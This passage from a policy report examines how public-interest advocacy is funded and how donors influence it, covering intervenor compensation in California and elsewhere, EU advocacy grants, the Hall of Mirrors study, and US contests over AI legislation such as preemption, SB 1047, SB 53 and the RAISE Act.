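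In March 2026, 32 organisations asked Lara to withdraw the rules, saying the draft would effectively end challenges to rate increases below 7 percent, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Thirty-two Groups Urge Insurance Commissioner to Withdraw Proposed Intervenor Regulations* (2026). Insurers often ask for slightly less than 7 percent, because the law guarantees a hearing on request only above that level for personal insurance. Consumer Watchdog says its challenges have saved more than $6 billion, over half of it in such cases. Like the utility figures, this claim comes from an interested party.

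Lara (2026) wrote in *Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara Response to letter opposing transparency and accountability reforms* that he would "not withdraw these regulations." By June he had withdrawn that version of the regulations to redo it, according to a Consumer Watchdog press release (2026).

A revised regulation took effect on 11 August. The California Department of Insurance's *Notice of New Regulation Effective August 11, 2026* (2026) says that the commissioner will reduce fees to a reasonable amount, judging whether the work was "reasonably necessary to a fair resolution of the matter" at the time the group did it. Nonprofits must submit their latest tax return, disclose conflicts of interest from the past 24 months and explain, with evidence, how they find out what consumers want.

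The last requirement addresses a weakness, because a group can claim to speak for consumers without asking them. But surveys are expensive, and a small group may have to pay for one before it knows whether it will recover any fees.

The California Department of Insurance had found both of the main insurance intervenors eligible for compensation earlier in 2026. On the day the new rules took effect, it asked both for more information (*Requests for and Findings of Eligibility to Seek Compensation*, 2026).

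The department denied three claims worth $324,760 from Consumer Watchdog and the Consumer Federation of California Education Foundation for work on rules meant to keep insurers in the state. It said the groups had made no substantial contribution, and the groups sued, according to E&E News' *Consumer groups sue California to recoup compensation for fire insurance work*.

In October, Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* (Balber, 2026) argued that further regulations would let insurers bypass public challenges. Kristin Rosi, the department's former chief administrative law judge, had sued in September, alleging illegal interference in decisions. The source for the lawsuit is *Lawsuit By Former Chief Administrative Law Judge Alleges Illegal Interference in Decisions* by Jamie Court (2026) of Consumer Watchdog, a party to the wider dispute.

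The commissioner decides how much to pay groups that challenge the commissioner's own decisions, and so can underpay groups they dislike, without abolishing the programme, or overpay groups they favour. Wisconsin has a similar arrangement for utilities, and advocates there told Westbrook and colleagues that the treatment of environmental groups had varied with the commissioners' politics. Michigan reduces this risk by giving the decision to a separate board, whose members may not have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups seeking grants.

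### Ontario pays business groups too

Ontario's energy regulator awarded intervenors C$5.25 million in the year to March 2015. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2016) lists the ten largest recipients, which received 89 percent of the money. Funding was about as concentrated in California, but the recipients there were quite different.

Six of the ten represented businesses, including manufacturers, landlords, power producers and industrial gas users. Together these six received C$2.1 million, or 40 percent of the total awarded. The largest recipient, with C$933,000, represented schools. Groups representing household consumers received less than half of the money.

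Factories and landlords may have good arguments for lower energy prices, and households may benefit too. But these businesses often want to shift costs onto households, and many could pay their own lawyers. A programme that pays any affected party can therefore leave the gap in resources between businesses and households largely unchanged, even if it leads to better-informed decisions.

Utilities complained that some groups duplicated the work of the regulator's staff. One utility, Hydro One, wanted intervenors to provide surveys, policy statements or minutes to show that they took direction from the people they claimed to represent. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre replied that intervenors lowered rates by 3.8 percent on average and cost little compared with the regulator's budget.

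Fremeth and Holburn, who also worked on the panel study of state advocates, warn that such estimates rarely explain clearly what would have happened otherwise. One of their own examples shows how carelessly people repeat these figures. The Illinois consumer advocate claimed to have saved customers more than $20 billion since 1984, a return of 300 percent. That return would require spending of about $5 billion, but the advocate's annual budget was about $1.6 million.

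In December 2015 Ontario passed a law that required the regulator to set up one or more ways to represent consumers in its proceedings. Fremeth and Holburn favoured an independent advocate with its own budget and the right to see utilities' documents.

### Two attempts at the federal level

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ran an early federal programme. In 1975 Congress authorised it to spend up to $1 million a year paying people who took part in its rule-making hearings, if they couldn't afford to attend and represented an interest that would otherwise go unheard. Unlike California's utilities commission, the FTC approved applications in advance and used public money.

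The programme drew opposition when the FTC tried to regulate several large industries at once, most controversially by restricting television advertising to children. Businesses and members of Congress complained that the commission was paying groups to support its own staff's proposals. In 1980 Congress restricted the programme along with the FTC's wider powers. The programme fell out of use, and Congress repealed it in 1994.

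The complaint had some force, because an agency that chooses whom to fund before a hearing can end up funding mostly allies, even if it only means to fund the most capable applicants. But groups that favour consumer regulation will often agree with a consumer agency, so a list of funded allies doesn't prove favouritism. The annual budget made the programme vulnerable whether or not the agency had played favourites. California's utilities programme needs no yearly appropriation, which may help explain why it has survived for more than forty years.

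The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate electricity transmission and gas pipelines. A 1978 law allowed it to compensate participants who suffer financial hardship, but only if they contributed substantially to persuading it to approve a position they had argued for. That is stricter than California's test, because a group whose evidence improves a decision it opposes gets nothing. The same law provided for an Office of Public Participation, which FERC opened in 2021.

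The office explains the process and helps people take part, but the proposal to pay intervenors has stalled. Consumer groups argue that FERC already has the authority to pay them. Opponents say Congress should first provide the money, since the original authorisation covered only the first few years. Meanwhile, some groups have received state money. Michigan's board, for instance, gave the state's Citizens Utility Board $71,500 for work at FERC and the regional grid operator.

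### The EU's grants to Finance Watch and Better Finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, members of the European Parliament worried that they heard almost only from banks about bank regulation. At Parliament's initiative, the Commission set up a pilot programme at the end of 2011 to fund expertise on the side of consumers and other users of financial services. The Commission has supported two Brussels organisations since then. Finance Watch covers subjects from bank safety to consumer credit, and Better Finance concentrates on small investors and pension savers.

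The EU's advocacy grants to Finance Watch and Better Finance don't depend on either group winning an argument in a particular case. The European Commission's *Evaluation report of the Union programme to support specific activities* (2020) puts the grants from May 2017 to the end of 2019 at €2.69 million for Finance Watch, which had 13 staff, and €1.09 million for Better Finance, which had 8. Together the two groups received about €1.4 million a year. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2014 that the financial industry spent at least €120 million a year on EU lobbying, more than 80 times as much.

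The EU pays at most 60 percent of eligible costs, so each group has to raise the other 40 percent. Better Finance relies mainly on membership fees and partnership contributions. Finance Watch got most of its outside money from the MAVA Foundation, through a programme that ran until the end of 2019. The cap encourages groups to find other supporters, but a group that relies on the full 60 percent also loses €150,000 of EU money for every €100,000 of matching money it can't replace.

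#### How the Commission judged the results

A contractor sent surveys to 309 people and organisations, received 179 responses and held 25 interviews. Respondents included the two groups' members, banking associations, consumer organisations and public authorities. The contractor also read the groups' annual reports and work programmes. It found very little about the groups in other publications, so most of the written evidence came from the groups themselves.

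Stakeholders told interviewers that the programme had improved financial policy-making and that policymakers felt better informed. The Commission concluded that the programme had generally met its objectives and that no other EU organisation covered a similar range of financial subjects in the same depth. It praised Finance Watch's use of social media and Better Finance's low costs.

Legislators also adopted some of the amendments the two groups had proposed to the law on a pan-European pension product, a private pension that people can keep when they move between EU countries. This is better evidence than favourable survey responses, because one can compare the proposed wording with the law. But members of Parliament or other groups may have wanted the same changes. The Commission says that nobody can attribute a law, or parts of it, to one organisation's advocacy.

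The survey's high response rate, 58 percent, makes it more useful than many of its kind. Banking associations had no obvious reason to flatter Finance Watch, so praise from them would mean more than praise from its members. But a respected group may still have little influence, because officials may value a clear paper on bank capital and then follow the finance ministries. The Commission was also evaluating a programme that it ran itself, for two groups that the law named as recipients.

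Since 2021 the grants have come under the EU's much larger Single Market Programme. The European Commission's *The interim evaluation of the Single Market Programme 2021-2027* (2025) covers subjects as varied as competition law and product testing. One section, on how the single market functions, covers about €238 million of spending over three years, so a couple of million euros for two advocacy groups is easy to overlook. The evaluation also uses similar kinds of evidence. For competition policy, for example, it proposes to judge results by feedback from authorities and user satisfaction.

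### Britain's levy for energy advocacy

In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice has a legal duty to represent energy consumers. It took over the job in 2014 from a public body that the government abolished. Energy companies pay for this work through a levy, which they pass on to customers. (Scotland now has its own public body, Consumer Scotland.)

Because of the levy, Citizens Advice knows its budget before the year begins, which California's intervenors do not. It can follow a subject for years without waiting for a case to open. It also has legal powers to obtain information from energy companies. Its local advisers hear every day from people who can't pay their bills, which gives it direct evidence of what consumers want. Many advocacy groups have trouble producing such evidence.

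Ministers oversee the budget, and Citizens Advice has to consult on an annual work plan. A government that disliked its advice could cut its funding without having to prove that any particular work was poor. Because only one organisation has this role, there is also less variety than in a Californian case where ten groups may take part.

In 2017 Citizens Advice estimated that energy network companies were making £7.5 billion in unjustified profits over eight years. The regulator later set much lower returns for the next period. Citizens Advice's work may have made the reduction politically easier, but interest rates had also fallen and the regulator was already reviewing its methods. As in California, the size of the companies' profits is weak evidence of how much of the reduction Citizens Advice caused.

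### Paying for seats in standards committees

Under a 2012 regulation, the EU funds the four organisations with non-voting seats on technical standards committees. One of them, the consumer body ANEC, gets nearly all its core funding from the EU and the European Free Trade Association.

The funding pays for attendance and expertise, and it works more like an advocacy grant than like California's system. Nobody checks afterwards whether an expert made a substantial contribution to a particular standard. The organisations report on their activities every year, so the Commission can see how many committees they attended. An expert who attended ten meetings without speaking might look more productive than one who found a serious mistake in a single draft.

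As another safeguard, the EU hires consultants to assess draft standards from the European standards bodies. They can catch a clause that falls short of the law even if every consumer representative missed it. But they review drafts that are nearly finished, whereas participants can change them from the start. They also check whether the text fits the law, not whether consumers would prefer something stricter.

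### What better evaluations would record

Auditors check whether groups followed the rules and received the right amount of money. Evaluators count reports and meetings and ask officials for their opinions of them. Neither estimates what officials would have decided if the funded group had not taken part.

Regulators could get closer to that without a lottery by having commission staff write down the price they would recommend after reading the utility's request but before reading the intervenors' evidence. If the final price moved towards an intervenor's figure on points that nobody else had raised, the intervenor would probably deserve some credit. The 2006 case in which Illinois commissioners allowed Commonwealth Edison less than their own staff had recommended shows how this might work. The comparison would miss any influence a group had on the staff's starting point through a reputation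 built over many years.

Boards that award grants in advance could also compare cases in which an applicant just qualified for money with cases in which one just missed out. Michigan awards grants to few groups each year, so collecting enough cases would take a long time. Pooling data from several states would help, but their rules differ.

Connecticut has gone furthest in requiring evaluation. Its law calls for an outside review of the programme's "performance, impact, and effectiveness", which officials expected to publish by the end of 2026. The programme opened in early 2024 and had five applicants in its first round, so the evaluators will have very few cases from which to estimate its impact.

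## Studies of donors' influence on the groups they fund

Money that lets a group take part in policy-making can also affect what the group argues. A donor might pay a group to change its position, or might choose groups that already agree. Either way, the group's position matches the donor's, so researchers need a way to tell which happened. In the most thorough attempt, researchers matched company foundations' grants with comments on US regulations.

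### Company grants and comments on US rules

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, started with 1,397 large American companies and found that 532 of them had charitable foundations. Foundations must list every grant above $5,000 on their tax returns. The researchers matched the recipients with comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016, and found that 11,002 recipients had commented at least once.

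In a given year, a company and a nonprofit picked at random had a 0.175 percent chance of commenting on the same rule. If the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points (76 percent) higher. For the average company, about one comment in ten coincided with a comment from a recent grantee.

The researchers then used software to compare the wording of the comments, giving more weight to rare words. After a recent grant, a company's comment and a nonprofit's were more alike by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation, a small shift that would move a typical pair from roughly the 50th to the 52nd percentile of similarity.

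The researchers also compared companies' comments with the discussion of comments that an agency publishes with its final rule. The discussion was closer to a company's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation, if one of its recent grantees had also commented on the rule. Agencies cited such companies 33 percent more often than other companies commenting on the same rule. The citation result covers only agencies that regularly name commenters, and the estimates were much smaller when the researchers included other agencies.

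If an agency's discussion of a rule resembles a company's comment, that doesn't prove the company changed the rule. Love found that agencies often cite comments they then reject. Companies may also enlist grantees on the rules they care about most, and they probably write their best comments on those rules too. Bertrand and colleagues adjusted for what each company spent on lobbying the agency, and the result barely changed, but lobbying reports don't show spending on individual rules.

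The companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that at some point commented on the same rule as their donor. The researchers roughly estimate that this was nearly half of what the companies spent on lobbying the agencies in the study. Most of this money presumably paid for ordinary charitable work.

### Changed positions or like-minded groups

A drug company may give to a patients' charity every year, and both may comment on health rules every year, without either influencing the other. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each company-charity pair with itself over time, to see whether the two were more likely to comment on the same rule just after a grant than in other years.

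Without this comparison, a recent grant is associated with a rise of 1.167 percentage points in the chance that donor and recipient comment on the same rule. Within the same pair, the rise is the 0.133 points reported above. Lasting ties between donors and recipients therefore account for nearly nine-tenths of the raw association.

The remainder is still hard to explain as coincidence. In the strictest version of the analysis, grants made in the year after a comment were not connected with it, but earlier grants were. If shared interests alone explained the connection, the order of grant and comment shouldn't matter much.

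The evidence that grants change the content of comments is weaker. Comments from the same company and nonprofit were 6.1 percent of a standard deviation more alike after a grant, but this result is significant only at the 10 percent level, looser than the usual 5 percent. When the researchers held the subject roughly constant by comparing similar companies and nonprofits writing to the same agency, the difference was 3.2 percent of a standard deviation, again significant only at the 10 percent level. They also checked whether grantees were using the donor's vocabulary to disagree with it, and found no link between grants and how closely the two comments matched in tone. This makes systematic disagreement unlikely, but it is not evidence of greater agreement.

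Bertrand and colleagues offer two readings of their results. In one, which they call "comments for sale", nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. In the other, companies fund groups that already agree with them, and the money lets those groups speak up. They can't rule out the second reading, because a company might notice when a group agrees with it and donate then.

Grants could mislead a regulator even if they changed no charity's position. Suppose twenty charities care about a proposed rule, ten on each side, and none can afford to comment. If a company covers the running costs of the ten that agree with it, the agency will hear only from charities on the company's side. An agency that knew about the grants could allow for them, but few officials read the foundation tax returns that list them.

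### Cases where documents came out

Leaks and journalism show that some groups changed their positions. The Florida branch of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light and then filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The state regulator cited these comments when it cut its energy-saving goals by 90 percent. The branch's director later said that supporting the utilities had been a condition of the funding. In St. Louis, the coal company Peabody stopped funding another NAACP branch after the branch criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency.

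The LGBT group GLAAD endorsed AT&T's attempt to take over T-Mobile without mentioning that AT&T's foundation funded GLAAD. When the press found out, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned.

These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how common such deals are. In other cases, the donor's influence is open to dispute. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for communities of color, and in 2011 both opposed parts of a mortgage rule. In Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, Greenlining's chief executive says that funders have never influenced its advocacy, and that when banks' comments resemble its own, it is because Greenlining persuaded the banks. That is possible, and measuring how similar the comments are can't show which side influenced the other.

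### AI companies' gifts

A study like this one would miss much of the AI industry's giving because it could not detect direct gifts from companies or their executives. Anthropic gave directly to Public First Action, and the public knows about the gift because Anthropic chose to announce it. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must list its grants on its tax return, but those returns appear long after the policy debates they might have affected.

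In July 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million over five years into a training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers. OpenAI had asked the White House for federal rules that would override state AI laws, but the union has opposed federal attempts to block those laws. The funding evidently did not win the union's agreement on that point, but no one knows whether the union would criticise the companies more sharply without the academy.

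Large Washington think tanks disclose more about their donors than most advocacy groups do. Brookings and the Center for a New American Security, for example, list their donors by size of gift, and technology companies appear on both lists. But the lists don't show which companies paid for work on AI, and an official reading a policy brief has to look up the donor list separately.

A dispute at another think tank, New America, shows why the source of general funding matters. In 2017 New America parted with a team that had praised an EU fine against Google, a major donor to the think tank. The team's leader, Barry Lynn, blamed pressure from Google, but New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied this and said Lynn had been a difficult colleague. Neither explanation rules out the other, and a donor may not need to say anything if managers already worry about its reaction.

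Academics can have industry ties too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined an article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to AI rules. Five of the article's seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of AI companies, had business affiliations that it did not disclose. The article later gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still didn't name them.

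Readers should have had that information, but they could not have told from it whether the argument was right. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the California working group on frontier AI, which recommended more transparency from developers. Casper and colleagues want regulation that produces more evidence, so they also take a side in the argument.

Hall of Mirrors found a stronger link between grants and comments on contentious rules and in industries that a few firms dominate. AI fits both descriptions, so AI companies' grants may matter more than average if those companies behave like the firms in the study. But research and policy organisations seemed to respond less to grants than other nonprofits did, though Bertrand and colleagues describe that result as marginal at best.

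### Donors concerned with catastrophic risk

Critics make a similar charge against philanthropists who worry about AI catastrophes. In October 2023, Politico reported that money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship programme. Politico later reported that Open Philanthropy had given over $15 million in 2023 to RAND, a research organisation that helped the Biden administration with its executive order on AI.

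Critics argue that grants from a few donors turned Washington's attention from discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs to hypothetical disasters. Some add that licensing powerful models would protect the largest developers from competition. They also point out that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of the grants, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it doesn't tell fellows what to advocate, and RAND says that funders don't determine its findings. Supporters say these donors paid for work on the risk from AI when hardly anyone else would. Groups funded by the same circle of donors also disagree publicly about basic questions, such as whether to pause AI development. This is evidence against the idea that donors dictate a single position, though all the groups start from the view that the risk is serious.

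At least one study has directly tested the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about other problems. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Congress may work differently, because committees have limited time to divide among issues.

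In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had also funded AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Whoever pays, the office gets an extra worker. It can ignore the fellow's advice, but it is likely to do more work on AI, a subject the donor cares about.

People who oppose regulation have also moved into government. Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are the largest donors to Leading the Future, to a senior White House post on AI in 2025. The government pays Krishnan's salary, unlike a funded fellow's, but his move raises the same worry about whose assumptions shape policy.

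A few large donors also fund groups that favour light regulation of AI. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally takes this position, has received large sums over many years from foundations connected to the industrialist Charles Koch, who sat on its board. Mercatus was sceptical of regulation long before AI became an issue, and many AI safety groups feared catastrophe before they received their largest grants. In both cases, donors seem more likely to have chosen people who already agreed with them than to have changed anyone's views through funding.

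A donor who only chooses like-minded groups can still change a debate greatly by deciding which views have full-time staff to promote them. The Center for AI Policy depended on such donors and closed when they stopped funding it, while its opponents kept their lobbyists.

Researchers could use the Hall of Mirrors method to study AI policy groups, because the AI Action Plan responses are public and many foundations publish the dates of their grants. They could check whether a group's positions changed after its first large grant, using groups that the same foundation funded later as a comparison. They would have to treat grants from Koch's foundations and Coefficient Giving the same way.

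### Public funding

Campaigners funded by a government could stay silent for fear of losing the grant, or drift towards the subjects the government pays for. Some leaders of European NGOs do fear losing money, according to the survey research on EU funding.

Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) tested whether government funding suppresses political activity, using data on American congregations and on nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul. They found that funded organisations were at least as politically active as others. The European survey similarly found that funded groups contacted policymakers about as often as unfunded ones.

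Both results measure only how much groups do, and a group could attend just as many meetings but ask for less. Some funded groups clearly do attack their funders. The EU-funded consumer federation BEUC, for example, strongly criticised the Commission's Digital Omnibus. Changes in what a group works on are harder to detect, since a group that moves from privacy to children's safety because of a grant may be as critical as before.

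### The European Parliament's dispute over NGO grants

In Brussels, the main accusation is that groups funded by the European Commission are too helpful to it. Conservative members of the European Parliament say the Commission used environmental grants to pay NGOs to lobby Parliament for the Commission's own green policies.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, examined grants to NGOs in *Transparency of EU funding granted to NGOs* (2025). It found that more than 12,000 NGOs received €7.4 billion under the EU's internal policies from 2021 to 2023 (Wahl, 2025, *ECA*). A small number received much of the Commission's direct funding, and the auditors doubted that the overall figures were reliable. The lead auditor, Laima Andrikienė, called the funding "too opaque", according to eNCA's *EU funding of NGOs 'too opaque', auditors find amid political storm*.

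The auditors found no NGO that had breached EU values, but Andrikienė cautioned that they had looked at a random sample of only 90 contracts (Euronews, *European Commission slammed for 'opaque' funding of NGOs*, 2025). If 2 percent of all contracts had a problem, a random sample of 90 would include none of them about one time in six.

The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, said in *ECA Report* that the auditors made no finding of "undue lobbying activities". In *Setting the record straight*, Kergueno (2025) objected that most of the questions applied equally to companies with EU grants. That is a fair complaint about the audit's scope, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the records on NGOs.

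Parliament then set up a working group on NGO funding. The socialist, liberal, green and left groups boycotted it, according to *Last week, the EPP did it again* (Giufrè, 2026), although five members voted against its report in November 2026, with seven in favour. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, says the working group examined 119 contracts with NGOs and consultants and flagged 63 for "reputational risk". The working group found no illegality and no proof that the Commission had required anyone to lobby Parliament.

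The report's argument is based on how closely the groups' plans matched the Commission's aims. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member of the centre-right European People's Party, described the match as almost perfect and said groups had to follow the Commission's political objectives to get the money, according to GeenStijl's *Rapport*. Earlier in the year, he had said the question was whether the grants were politically undesirable, not whether they were illegal.

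The groups reply that they write their own plans. Katzemich (2026) explains in *Defunding* that applicants must describe in detail how they would use the money, and says that critics have presented these descriptions as the Commission's orders. Patrick ten Brink, who heads the EEB, says in *Under attack* that its work programme comes from its member organisations.

Gotink's evidence has the same weakness as a similarity score. A programme that pays for environmental work will attract groups that want more of it, so a close match would appear even if no group had changed its plans. Comparing a group's plans before and after its first grant would be more informative, as would checking whether applicants the Commission turned down lobbied for different things.

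But the conservatives have a point even if there were no secret orders. If a company can distort a debate by funding only groups that already agree with it, so can the Commission. The Commission proposes laws, so it should be careful about funding one side of the argument when Parliament amends them. Its defenders answer that business already pays for the other side. Katzemich compares €15.6 million in operating grants for climate and environmental work with €382 million in lobbying by the biggest companies and business associations. The comparison is uneven because the business figure covers every subject and the groups have other income, but the gap is probably still wide.

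The report recommends barring NGOs from using EU money for lobbying and excluding, for at least five years, those that break the rule. Mulder says it also calls for a complete ban on operating grants, which pay for an organisation's general costs. Such a ban could affect EU-funded consumer bodies that work on AI and finance, as well as environmental groups. The recommendations are not binding but are meant to shape the next EU budget.

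### Safeguards

Bertrand and colleagues favour disclosure, so that regulators can discount comments from groups with a stake in pleasing a donor. They base this on a theoretical model, and experiments in other settings suggest that officials could discount too little or too much. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimate was high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount enough to make up for it. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) found the opposite problem among doctors, who trusted industry-funded drug trials less even when the trials were well designed.

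Disclosure would at least be easier to use if it came with the comment. The US Supreme Court requires outside groups that file briefs to say in them whether anyone else helped pay for the brief. The House of Representatives requires witnesses to declare relevant federal grants and foreign government payments, but under that rule a witness whose think tank depends on an AI company's money need not disclose that funding.

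Caps limit how much a group relies on one donor, and American tax law has a mild version. To count as a public charity, a group normally needs at least a third of its support from the public, and each donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2 percent of total support. If a charity raises $5 million over five years, including $4 million from one billionaire and $1 million from small donors, its public support is $1.1 million, or 22 percent. It can then keep its status only by showing that it seriously seeks wider support. But money from another public charity counts in full, so the billionaire can avoid the 2 percent limit by giving through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that such a charity manages. A strict cap would also hurt new groups, which often begin with one donor.

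Long, unrestricted grants make it safer to criticise a funder, at least until renewal approaches. The Center for Effective Philanthropy has surveyed recipients of MacKenzie Scott's large unrestricted gifts, and their leaders reported stronger finances. That is evidence about capacity, but to test independence, researchers would need to check whether groups with five years of guaranteed money disagree with their donors more than groups with one year do.

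Pooled funds and arm's-length boards, such as Michigan's, put some distance between a group and the people it might offend. Their record shows that they can run a grants programme, but not how they affect grantees' independence.

A board could answer Gotink's objection without ending the EU grants, because the board, rather than the Commission department that drafts a law, would choose which groups to fund. Appointing the board would be harder, because if Parliament chose its members, the majority that wants to end the grants could pick people who would rarely award any.

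## Case histories: how AI policy contests ended and what money explains

In most of the best-known contests over AI rules, AI companies had more money than the public-interest groups opposing them, but the companies still lost some of these contests. The public-interest groups rarely won alone, however. Their allies included state governors, pop stars and one of the AI companies, so a victory doesn't necessarily mean that the groups' own money and staff decided the outcome.

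### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. When Congress overrides state laws, which is called preemption, it usually replaces them with a federal rule, but this bill included no replacement.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Child-safety groups, unions, civil rights organisations and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban. So did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who didn't want to lose their own powers.

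Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, tied it to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then abandoned it. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

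That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz also voted for removal once the compromise collapsed, and a day earlier the five-year version had seemed to have a real chance. By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but it wasn't in the final text.

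President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that litigates on privacy and civil liberties, argued at each step that the administration has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

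EPIC may well be right about the law, but Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court had ruled. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mostly on notices to the public. EPIC said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024 and the legislature had already postponed it once.

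In Congress, supporters of preemption have had to offer more in return. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

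The same two members' FRONTIER Act has a narrower ban. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three areas cover most of what the California and New York laws on advanced models do. The ban would not affect general consumer law, protections for children or rules for businesses that use AI.

After Democrats won the House in the midterms, Trahan proposed turning the bill into a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. Even so, the proposal is close to the opposite of what the industry wanted in 2025.

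As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden state AI laws. Lobbying budgets can't explain this, since the side that wanted preemption had more money throughout. State officials had their own reasons to resist, Republicans were divided, and an ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. EPIC and the child-safety groups supplied arguments and probably helped hold senators to their positions, but they were defending laws that would stay in force if Congress did nothing.

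### Safety laws in California and New York

In the contest over California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, public-interest groups were trying to change the status quo rather than defend it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and refrain from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state could have sued them if a disaster followed.

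Encode and two other nonprofits sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. Anthropic gave tentative support after Wiener accepted some of the amendments it asked for, which narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it was too broad and might stifle innovation, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He also objected that it regulated models by their size, regardless of how people used them. A company that had lost in the legislature could still defeat the bill by persuading the governor alone.

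Newsom then appointed a working group, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. The new bill kept the safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It had no shutdown requirement, no outside audits and no new liability for disasters, and it capped fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

The bill that passed required much less of companies than the one that failed, so its passage was not a clear victory for Encode's three employees over the whole industry. The working group also gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign. Encode's persistence still mattered in at least one respect, because a group that had run out of money after the veto could not have come back the following year.

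New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process more quickly. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its opponents included the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

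In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only after replacing much of its text with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter reporting deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state also gained an oversight office within its financial regulator.

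Money explains this outcome better than it explains the preemption fight. A company with several full-time lobbyists can follow a bill from the public hearings into the governor's office, where the RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases. But the groups' success in California also helped limit what they could get in New York, because it made Hochul's position easier. Once California had a law the companies could accept, they could ask New York to match it, and any stricter rule looked like the start of the patchwork they complained about.

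### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the June primary would effectively decide the seat. His main opponent was Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants one federal framework, had announced in November 2025 that it would try to stop Bores because of the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, defended him.

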